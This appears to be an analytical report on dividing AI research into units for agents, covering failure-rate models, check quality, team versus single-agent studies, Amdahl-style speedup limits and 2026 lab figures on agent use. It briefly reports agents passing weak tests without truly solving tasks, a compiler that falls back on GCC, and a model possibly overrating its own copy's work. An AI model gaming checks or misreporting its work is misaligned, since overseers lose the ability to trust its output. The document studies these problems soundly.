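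After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 in fees, the agents had a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor. However, the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produces even with all its optimizations turned off. For one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, the compiler's output was over 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32, so it calls GCC for that part, which Carlini describes as cheating. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini had to add stricter automatic tests to stop this.

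The $20,000 also leaves out Carlini's own labor, most of which went into the tests and the environment the agents worked in. The tests had to print only a few lines, because long output fills up an agent's context. They also needed a fast mode that ran 1% or 10% of the cases, because the agents can't keep track of time and would otherwise spend hours on testing. Most importantly, the tests had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem.

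Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner was generally impressed but thought it resembled a competent textbook implementation more than an experimental research compiler. This is roughly what one would expect, because existing test suites and an existing compiler defined success, and the agents could meet that standard without a new idea about compilers.

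### How big should a unit be?

Smaller units are safer because an agent's chance of success falls as a task gets longer. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of this decline, using results from the evaluation organization METR on 170 software and reasoning tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, where the minutes are those a human would need. Its probability of success is then

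success = 2^(−t/h),

where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the probability. This is what one would expect if a task is a chain of steps and failure at any of them ruins the whole.

Suppose h is 4 hours and a job would take a person 16 hours. An agent that tries the whole job succeeds with probability 2^(−4), or about 6%, so it needs 16 attempts on average. At 16 agent-hours per attempt, a success takes an average of 256 agent-hours. If the job is split into sixteen one-hour units, and each unit is checked and redone if it fails, each attempt at a unit succeeds with probability 2^(−1/4), or about 84%. A unit then needs about 1.19 attempts on average, and the whole job takes about 19 agent-hours.

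All of the saving comes from the check. Without it, the chance that all sixteen units are right would be 0.84¹⁶, the same 6%. A faulty check loses part of the benefit. If p is a unit's chance of success and f is the share of bad units that the check passes, an accepted unit is correct with probability p/(p + (1 − p)f). With p at 0.84 and f at 20%, each accepted unit has a 96% chance of being correct, but the chance that all sixteen are correct is only 55%. Lowering f to 5% raises that chance to 86%.

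These figures assume that units fail independently, that checking takes no time and never rejects good work, and that a failed attempt runs to its full length before anyone notices. The last assumption exaggerates the advantage of splitting. If agents stopped as soon as they went wrong, the undivided job would take about 87 agent-hours per success and the divided one about 17.

The model also leaves out the extra time that dividing the work adds, so smaller units always appear better in it. Suppose that briefing an agent, checking its work and merging the result add 15 minutes to every attempt. Sixteen hours of work then takes about 24 agent-hours in one-hour units, 34 in four-hour units and 41 in ten-minute units. The best size is about 65 minutes, and it would be longer with better agents and shorter with quicker checks.

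Ord has since changed his mind about the constant failure rate. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, a standard formula that lets the failure rate rise or fall over time, and found that the rate fell for every model. In terms of the half-life h, the formula is success = 2^(−(t/h)^k), where k = 1 gives the constant rate and a smaller k concentrates the risk nearer the start. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts this result and puts k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. The example then changes as follows.

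| | Constant rate (k = 1) | Falling rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole job succeeds | 6% | 20% |
| Agent-hours per success, whole job | 256 | 79 |
| One-hour unit succeeds | 84% | 74% |
| All sixteen right, no check | 6% | 0.8% |
| Agent-hours, sixteen units with a perfect check | 19 | 22 |
| All sixteen right, check passes 20% of bad units | 55% | 34% |
| All sixteen right, check passes 5% of bad units | 86% | 76% |

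When an agent's failure rate falls as it works, splitting a job without checking the pieces does harm. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* goes further and argues that dividing a long plan among several agents is strictly worse than letting one agent retry, because each new agent starts at the high initial failure rate. This is correct if the pieces are unchecked. With a good check, the divided job still takes 22 agent-hours instead of 79, so the objection is a reason to put more effort into checks.

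The exact numbers are too uncertain to rely on heavily. Hamilton found that the Weibull formula and METR's curve fit about equally well, and they differ most at very high success rates. According to Ord, the longest task an agent can do with 99% reliability is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. For the agent in the example, that length is about three and a half minutes under the constant-rate model and about 12 seconds under the falling-rate model. Neither is long enough for a useful piece of research, so a lab can't avoid checking by making its units small.

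The chain of steps may itself be the wrong explanation. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another that fits the data about as well, in which a task's length measures how hard the task is, much as a chess player's rating measures how hard the player is to beat. If that is right, a 16-hour job may be a single hard problem, and cutting it into sixteen pieces may leave the hard part intact in one of them.

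### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the most extreme experiment in splitting, in which each agent made a single move in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models usually fail beyond five or six disks when they try to write out the whole solution.

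In this system, each agent saw only the current position, the previous move and the strategy. It returned the next move and the new position, which went to the next agent. Several agents answered each step, and the system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were often signs of confusion. If an agent is right with probability p and the winning margin is k votes, the chance of getting all s steps right is at least roughly

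(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

With an error rate of one in 1,000, using a single agent per step would leave almost no chance of finishing the puzzle. The formula gives a 99.9% chance if the winning answer at each step must lead by three votes. GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, completed the puzzle without a mistake.

Meyerson and colleagues found that cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per agent, so the smallest possible unit was best. The example above favors units of about an hour because each unit has an overhead, whereas a Hanoi move has almost none. The researchers also supplied the strategy in the prompt, decided in advance what counted as a step, and designed a format that carried everything the next agent needed. They could work out the right answer to any step, which let them estimate the error rate before the full run. They say they were testing whether models can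 carry out instructions, not whether models can work out what to do. A research lab is trying to find out most of what they supplied.

Voting also needs errors to be random. In two runs over the same 10,000 Hanoi moves, no move went wrong both times. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports that the same approach failed on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places. Most moves were easy, but on a few the model o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way. More votes made the wrong answer more likely to win, so the false-pass rate of majority voting on those moves was close to 100%.

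They solved this by making the units larger. When agents disagreed about a move, each had to work out the next eight moves, so that a bad choice could lead to a visible contradiction. This let o4-mini solve the puzzle with 13 pieces on each side, while one-move units failed beyond 11. Different models also made mistakes on different moves, which suggests that a lab should use different models to check one another's work when it can.

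### How much is a passing test worth?

Research code has no right answer to vote on, so labs rely heavily on tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) measured how far such tests can be trusted, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. Four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

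People disagree about what is good enough, so METR also gave the reviewers human patches that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers approved only 68% of these. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests were not fit to merge. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem. The human versions of these changes averaged only about 17 lines.

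METR's figures allow a rough estimate of f, the share of bad work that a check lets through. Agents passed the tests in about 56% of attempts, but the adjusted rate of acceptable patches was only 32%. So of every 100 attempts, about 68 were unacceptable, and the tests let through about 24 of those, or 35%. With the constant failure rate and a check this weak, all sixteen units in the earlier example would be acceptable only 36% of the time. That estimate is too low for code, since clumsy style in one unit doesn't usually ruin the next, but the tests are still far from a perfect check.

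The agents in the study had one attempt and no feedback, and METR expects better instructions would fix many of the faults. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old. METR's earlier *Research update towards reconciling slowdown with time horizons* (2025) used longer tasks and an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. Reviewers in that earlier study looked for problems that the tests don't cover, such as missing documentation and hard-to-maintain code.

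Later work has tried to build the maintainers' judgment into the check. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, from June 2026, presents a benchmark of 150 tasks by more than 20 open-source maintainers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark grades each patch with hidden tests and a maintainer's list of criteria, which covers style and conventions as well as behavior. Cognition reports a false-positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. It also found that even the most capable models at the time of release struggled to meet the benchmark's standard.

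Tightening a check can make it reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that many tests in open-source projects are too strict in this way, because a programmer wrote them to confirm one particular change. The descriptions, final code and tests often don't form a self-contained task, since the people involved had settled the details in conversation. A lab that turns its old projects into units for agents will have the same problem, because much of what its researchers agreed on was never written down.

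Good checks therefore take a lot of work to build. Each FrontierCode task took about 40 hours of effort. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that this problem is general, because AI has made plausible research easy to produce but not comparably easy to verify. Ma proposes that researchers publish their claims, evidence and assumptions as a map of linked parts that others could check one at a time, but concedes that dividing an argument this way takes expert judgment and that the right division varies between fields. Spending 40 hours is reasonable for a check that agents will use on hundreds of attempts, but much harder to justify for a question that a lab needs to answer only once.

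## Which research work resists being split?

Even a perfect check on one piece of work is of limited use if the piece depends heavily on others. In 1962, Herbert Simon described "nearly decomposable" systems, in which the links within each part are much stronger than the links between parts, so people can safely work on the parts separately.

Simon's example was a building with perfect insulation on the outside, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the temperatures within a room even out in hours, but those between rooms take days. Over a few hours, each room is almost unaffected by the others. Over days, the other rooms matter only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough. Agents whose parts of a project are only weakly linked to the rest could work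 in a similar way, each working alone for a while and then reading a short summary of what had changed elsewhere.

Simon also describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations at random needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average to open it. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs about 500. The faulty safe has the same ten dials, but it is easier to open because the burglar can tell when one dial is right without knowing anything about the other nine.

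Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were common in nature. A later commentary, *The architecture of complexity*, points out that real systems also have connections that cut across their parts, and that Simon hoped these would matter less. But they can become important as a system grows, as the link between Moonshot's optimizer and the attention logits did. A division of labor that suits a proxy experiment may therefore be wrong for the full run.

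### Splitting too finely

Designers usually have to divide the work before they know where the strong links are. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) simulates what happens when they guess wrong. Each design has 30 yes-or-no decisions, which truly form five groups of six. Each decision contributes a random amount between 0 and 1 that depends on its own setting and those of related decisions, nearly all in the same group. The design's performance is the average contribution, so a random design scores about 0.5.

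The simulated designers can't see the real groups. They divide the decisions into equal modules, from one module of 30 to 30 modules of one. In each period, every module picks one of its decisions at random and reverses it if that would raise the module's own score. All the modules do this at the same time.

After 100 periods, the design with five modules, which matched the real groups, averaged 0.680. The undivided design reached 0.663 and was still improving slowly. The design with 30 modules made little progress after the tenth period, fluctuating between 0.565 and 0.575, although 3,000 changes were considered in that design and only 100 in the undivided one. A change that improved one decision's contribution often lowered the contributions of several decisions in other modules, which were changing at the same time.

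Putting the boundaries in slightly wrong places did little harm. With six modules of five decisions or three modules of ten, every boundary is in the wrong place, yet neither division did significantly worse than the correct one. Ten modules of three did do worse. Their boundaries include all the correct ones, but they also cut every real group in half.

Ethiraj and Levinthal also let ten organizations copy one another's better modules, much as a lab might combine the best results from many agents. When copying was the only way to improve, splitting too finely did less harm than splitting too coarsely. When the modules also kept changing on their own, splitting too finely was again the worse mistake. Ethiraj and Levinthal therefore advise unsure designers to keep more of the work together.

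Intel's Itanium chip is a real example. Up to 500 people worked on it in groups without knowing exactly how the pieces would fit together. When the team first assembled the modules in mid-1996, the chip was far too big to manufacture economically. Later, engineers who sped up slow signals in one module often forced others to redesign their own modules.

The simulation's conditions are harsher than those an AI lab has to work under, because changes to its modules are accepted without anyone testing the whole system. A lab can test the combined model after each merge and undo any change that made it worse, at least if the model is small enough to test that often.

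### Serial and parallel research

Research can also resist splitting because one result has to come before the next. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs*, a post about which AI safety research to give to agents, calls a research direction serial if it has a central obstacle that researchers must make progress on first and don't understand well enough to divide. Much theoretical work on the nature of intelligence is like this. A direction is parallel if it has many threads that people can work on without much overlap. One example is AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they can't be trusted, where researchers can start new projects without waiting for others to finish.

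Whether work can be done in parallel is separate from how long each task takes. The post's example is building high-quality datasets and training environments, where many people can work at once but each item takes a long time. A thousand agents could build a thousand datasets in the time one agent takes to build one, but they couldn't build a single dataset a thousand times faster. Debugging, by contrast, is often a series of five-minute steps, each of which depends on the result of the previous one.

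Frontier research mixes parallel and sequential work. On a scaling ladder like Microsoft's, researchers can test fifty proposed changes at once, but each round builds on the best changes from the last. Agents can test more changes in each round and perhaps finish it sooner, but the rounds still have to run in order.

The same post warns that parallel work can produce results faster than anyone can judge them. Its example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain models through their internal computations. A method that explained 40–60% of a behavior looked like good progress, though the part that mattered might only have appeared at 99%. A lab could split such a field among thousands of agents and still learn little, because the field's weak point is how it measures success.

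### One agent or a team?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested when a team of agents does better than one agent. They gave single agents and teams the same tools, the same instructions and the same overall computing budget, so each member of a team had less to spend. They tried four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents worked alone and the system joined their answers together.
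- In a centralized team, a lead agent divided the work and checked the results.
- In a decentralized team, all the agents discussed the task with one another.
- A hybrid team had a leader and some direct discussion.

The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations. The table shows the change in each team's success rate relative to that of a single agent.

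| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software problems | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Records of the agents' work help explain the extremes. In the financial tasks, one agent could study news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third the effects on its operations, before the leader combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent that had to make a wall looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A centralized team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Two of these three subtasks were unnecessary, because looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every agent could already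 see the inventory. This is a small example of the problem Conway warned about, where a design organization needs work to do.

The large losses in Minecraft are more likely due to the tasks being sequential than to a single agent already doing well. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to do harm when one agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, and one agent succeeded 57% of the time in Minecraft. But one agent did even better on the office tasks, and the best team there still improved on it slightly.

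The software result is discouraging for AI labs, because fixing bugs in a large program is closer to their work than financial research is. But it is weak evidence, since the researchers used only 20 software problems per combination. The teams had at most four agents, and the newest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. The experiment measured how well a team uses a fixed budget, not how much sooner it finishes. Teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens to match one agent's performance, and a lab in a hurry might be willing to use that many.

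A newer study, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), varied the number of agents and measured how efficiently the group used its tokens. Efficiency did not change in proportion to the number of agents, and the overhead of unstructured communication grew with the group, as expected from Conway's count of possible pairs. Structured coordination kept that overhead down, but it doesn't remove a dependency between two tasks.

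### Ten minutes and someone else's notes

In late 2018 the research organization Ought tested whether groups of people could solve hard problems through small, self-contained steps. A programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had never seen the problem. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, and one programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each. The 103 volunteers worked on 40 problems for a combined 48 hours and solved four.

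That is an average of 72 minutes per problem, so a lack of total time is probably not the whole explanation. But some problems received much more work than others, the players had little practice, and Ought did not run a rigorous comparison with people working alone.

The longest relay had 41 players and failed, probably because nobody fixed an error in one line of code. Finding the error required understanding both the problem and the program, and a ten-minute turn was too short for that. One participant recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. Players did better when a predecessor had left a clear next step that they could do without understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

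Crowdsourcing researchers had more success with specialists and longer tasks. *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* describes teams of online experts who did linked tasks while software managed the handoffs. These teams made design prototypes, courses and animations in half the work time of teams that managed themselves. Jobs like these have fairly predictable stages, so a planner can write most of the tasks in advance.

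Less predictable work went less well. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) studied 22 workers in six crowd teams, each with a complex web-development project. The planned workflows helped workers coordinate but often prevented them from changing the plan as they learned more. Since complex projects need such changes, Retelny and colleagues suggest that the problem may be a basic limit of fixed workflows, which better planning would not fix. Other crowd organizations, which could create teams and train experts when plans changed, did manage open-ended projects.

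### What carries over to agents

*Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) draws on 107 papers to examine how crowdsourcing methods apply to chains of language-model steps. Its suggestions for creative work include collecting diverse answers and using adaptable structures. These are close to what Retelny and colleagues found missing in fixed workflows.

Some of the relay's problems were specific to humans. An agent can read ten pages of notes in seconds, so handovers take it much less time. Carlini's agents also worked from their predecessors' notes and code, but they succeeded. This was probably because each failed compiler test gave the next agent something definite to fix, whereas Project Euler confirms only the final answer.

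Longer context and better memory would make handovers even easier, but they would also weaken the case for splitting. An agent that can keep a whole project in its context does not need someone to divide it up, and is more likely to notice when two parts conflict. Splitting would then be mainly a way to save time. Better memory might also help with fixed workflows, because a lead agent could easily rewrite the plan after every result. It is less certain that the agent would rewrite the plan well, since agents are weak at choosing what to do next. Even with better memory, an agent would still have to wait for an experiment to finish before using its result.

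### When part of the work stays slow

Suppose a lab gives agents all the work it can divide and leaves the rest unchanged. Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup. If 80% of the work becomes 50 times faster and 20% does not change, the total time falls to 0.2 + 0.8/50 = 0.216 of what it was, so the whole becomes 4.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents would make it only 5 times faster. Splitting half of the slow work into units that agents can also do 50 times faster would raise the overall speedup to 8.5, so redesigning the work may help more than getting better agents.

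Checking the agents' output can also make the slow part longer. If it adds human work equal to 10% of the original total, the speedup falls from 4.6 to 3.2. Anthropic has already found human review to be a bottleneck.

One objection is that the law assumes a fixed mix of work. When code becomes almost free, researchers can write ten quick programs instead of spending a week deciding which one to write. Economists describe such substitution with a more general formula:

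speedup = (1 − p + p·s^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1)),

where p is the share of time that the faster work used to take, s is how much faster it has become, and σ measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If σ is 0, no replacement is possible and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, it becomes s^p. In the example above, the speedup is 4.6 if σ is 0, about 10 if σ is 0.5 and about 23 if σ is 1. The answer therefore depends heavily on a number that is hard to measure.

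Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, found a way to estimate the gain without knowing σ precisely. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If code could not replace any other work, researchers could have used at most twice as much code, however fast agents wrote it. So either researchers were substituting code for other work, or much of the new code was of little use.

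Kwa first assumes that the new code is as valuable as the old, that researchers divide their time sensibly, and that agents speed up only coding. Each researcher then gets about 2.8 times as much done, and σ makes little difference. If σ is 0.5, agents must have made coding about 23 times faster, and researchers now spend only 17% of their time on it and get about 2.75 times as much done. If σ is 2, coding is only about five times faster but takes up 83% of their time, and they get about 2.9 times as much done.

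The assumption about the code's value is the weakest. In an early-2025 trial by METR, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. People also write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa allows for some of this and estimates a gain of about 2.5-fold. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks useful code might really have increased only 2.5-fold, which would reduce the gain to about 1.6-fold.

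Kwa's argument is a good reason not to treat Amdahl's limit as fixed, but substitution works better for some tasks than for others. Testing ten variants can replace much of the thought about which one will work, while it is much harder to see how more code could replace deciding which problem is worth solving.

### Computing power

These estimates concern labor, but a lab also has a limited number of chips. The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text, so a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, needs about 100 times as much computation. A lab that could complete 1,000 small runs in a week could complete only ten of the larger ones. If 1,000 agents each had an idea worth testing at the larger size, 990 would have to wait, and adding agents would only lengthen the queue. The agents also run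 on chips that could be running experiments.

Agents can ease this limit by choosing experiments better, making training code more efficient and stopping bad runs early. Proxy experiments also help, to the extent that their results hold at larger scale. There is wide disagreement over the value of faster labor, including how much these measures achieve.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a simple model in which research speed is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is how fast the staff work and C is the computing power available for experiments. If the staff worked four times faster with the same computing power, research would go about 2.1 times faster. Redwood assumes that this research accounts for two-thirds of AI progress and that bigger training runs account for the rest, so overall progress would be 1.75 times faster.

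Doubling overall progress would require staff to work about 5.3 times faster. Redwood interprets the model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as requiring a factor of about 8. Anthropic's staff survey suggested that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, and in April 2026 the company estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times that. Redwood doubts both figures. Its own low-confidence guess at the time was that AI help was equivalent to staff working about 1.55 times faster.

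Redwood considers labor exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible, and its own range covers much of the disagreement.

| Estimate | How much faster staff must work to double AI progress |
|---|---|
| Redwood's model, labor exponent 0.7 | 3.7 times |
| Redwood's model, labor exponent 0.55 | 5.3 times |
| AI Futures Project | about 8 times |
| Redwood's model, labor exponent 0.3 | 21 times |
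| Anthropic, April 2026 | about 40 times |

Redwood's model would produce Anthropic's figure only if the exponent on labor were about 0.25, which would make computing power three times as important as labor. But the survey may not have measured productivity as Redwood defines it, so the figure and the model may disagree less than they appear to in the table.

These figures also assume that everyone works faster at everything, which Redwood Research calls serial labor acceleration. Redwood considers multiplying the number of workers by the same factor much less useful. Copying agents mostly adds workers, so a lab may need far more than five times the labor to double its progress. Redwood trusts its formula only for changes of less than about 30-fold, well short of the 900-fold increase in mental labor that Forethought asked researchers to imagine. The shortage of chips should matter least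 for proxy experiments that need little compute and most for problems that appear only in a very large run, as Moonshot's exploding logits did.

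## How far have AI labs reorganized their research around agents?

OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures in 2026 on how much of their research work agents do, and METR spent part of the summer and fall examining Anthropic's internal data. The figures leave little doubt that researchers at both companies rely on agents every day. They are weaker evidence that the companies have reorganized their research, because most of them measure activity, which would also rise if researchers did the same jobs with better tools.

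### Agent hours at OpenAI

In its September report, OpenAI added up its agents' running time in "agent-workdays" of eight hours each. Before June 2026, the research organization's agents ran for less time in total than its people worked. By mid-August, the organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* works this out as 24.8 hours of agent activity for each eight-hour human day, including the time of subagents, which other agents start. Agents can run through the night, so this amounts to about one agent per person working around the clock. An hour on a dead end counts as much as an hour that fixes a bug. The human side of the ratio is broad too, since OpenAI's "researchers" include people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

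OpenAI published a second report on November 18. By October, agents' average running time had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| OpenAI's measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |
| Value of daily agent use, median researcher | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
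| Value of daily agent use, 90th percentile | over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 |
| Success without human help, 2–4 hour tasks | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success without human help, 4–8 hour tasks | 13% (March) | 35% |

The dollar figures are what the same use would cost outside customers at OpenAI's list prices. Nobody paid the $23,000 that Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, treats as a bill run up by top researchers, and about a tenth of researchers used even more. The median rose roughly fourfold in two months, while average running time didn't quite double. This may be partly because researchers switched to more expensive models, one of the causes OpenAI suggested, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

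In OpenAI's November figures, more than two-thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents at once. This could mean that researchers now divide their projects into parallel pieces, which would be a real change in how they work, or that the agents divide the work themselves. OpenAI's September figures on simultaneous agents include subagents, and if the November figures do too, a researcher could reach four with a single request.

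In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The company's computing power grew a lot over the same period, so agents can't account for all of the increase.

### What the agents do, and how often they succeed

OpenAI sorted its agents' output tokens by the type of research work they served. In January, the largest category was research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, and technical help and monitoring training runs had grown notably. High-level planning still made up a very small share of the tokens.

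That share would probably be small even if agents did all the planning, because a decision to drop a project takes a few sentences, while the project's code may take thousands of lines. Better evidence comes from OpenAI, which says its people still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

To measure success, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how tasks turned out, and grouped the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person. The September analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. This probably favors work with a clear result, such as writing a training script that either runs or crashes, over work such as advising on a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the agent's advice was good.

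Over the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The table shows rates from the November report, which used an updated method and counted only successes without human intervention. These rates are compatible with OpenAI's announcement that it has an automated "research intern", because the company defines an intern as a system that works under human direction. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

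The rates also allow a rough test of Toby Ord's models of agent failure. If the risk of failure were constant, a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would imply about 21% on tasks twice as long. The actual rate was 35%, closer to the roughly 31% predicted by Ord's revised model, in which the risk falls as a task goes on. For March, the revised model predicts 11%, and the actual rate was 13%. These results give some support to the revised model, although researchers may simply be choosier about which long tasks they hand over.

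Average success rates hide large differences between types of task. OpenAI estimated that from August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without intervention 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. Coding is supposed to be what agents do best, but a lab needs a more specific description than "good at code" to decide which work to hand over.

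OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise in the success rate since March may not be due only to better agents. The September data support this concern, because monitoring, where agents do especially well, was one of the categories that grew notably. However, OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. The published figures don't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of better models.

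Researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said that the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in 2026, had come from people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

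OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6), since 60% of the team could do equally well with them. But the question was hypothetical, and people who expected to fall back on slightly older agents would have given lower answers than people who imagined having none. Respondents would give up a smaller share of computing power than of headcount, which fits the view that computing power is the scarcer input.

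### Anthropic's account of its own work

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Code per engineer also rose eightfold, but Anthropic calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

The company also tracks how often Claude succeeds at open-ended tasks, which aren't fully specified and have no solution the engineer can picture in advance. The rate was 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and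 confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with an estimated two or three days for a person.

Another copy of Claude judged these sessions, and it counted one as a success only if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. This rule is strict, but it can still count a flawed session as a success if the engineer overlooked the mistake. The rate is also not comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because the companies chose different tasks and used different judges. An open-ended request can still have a very clear test of success. In the case of the crashing jobs, nobody knew the cause in advance, but everyone could see whether the jobs still crashed.

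In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads. Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic weights each task by the human working time it represents, and the ratings come partly from Claude.

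This index is a more direct measure of reorganization than Claude's share of the code. If a programmer dictates every function to Claude and checks each one, the code counts as Claude's even though Claude didn't lead the work. The gap between 80% and 26% suggests that people still closely directed the work behind much of Claude's code.

Because the index weights work by time, it gives little importance to decisions that are quick to make but have serious consequences if wrong. Claude could therefore lead nearly all the work by this measure while people still chose every project. A model may also overrate work by a copy of itself, though this bias would need to have grown enormously since February to account for the whole increase.

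### METR's assessment

Anthropic invited METR, an outside group, to check whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Over 11 weeks from mid-August, a small team studied Anthropic's data on the performance of released and unreleased models, training computation, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies have given it access to their models.

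The published estimate comes from an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. On this measure, Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that including other labs' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, and that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

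METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's model improvement, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If this means 80% of the extra progress, then without AI's help Anthropic would now be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. But it could not run a controlled experiment, because it could not observe Anthropic working without agents over the same period.

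Outsiders can't examine most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely and lists the important evidence it had to leave out. It also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

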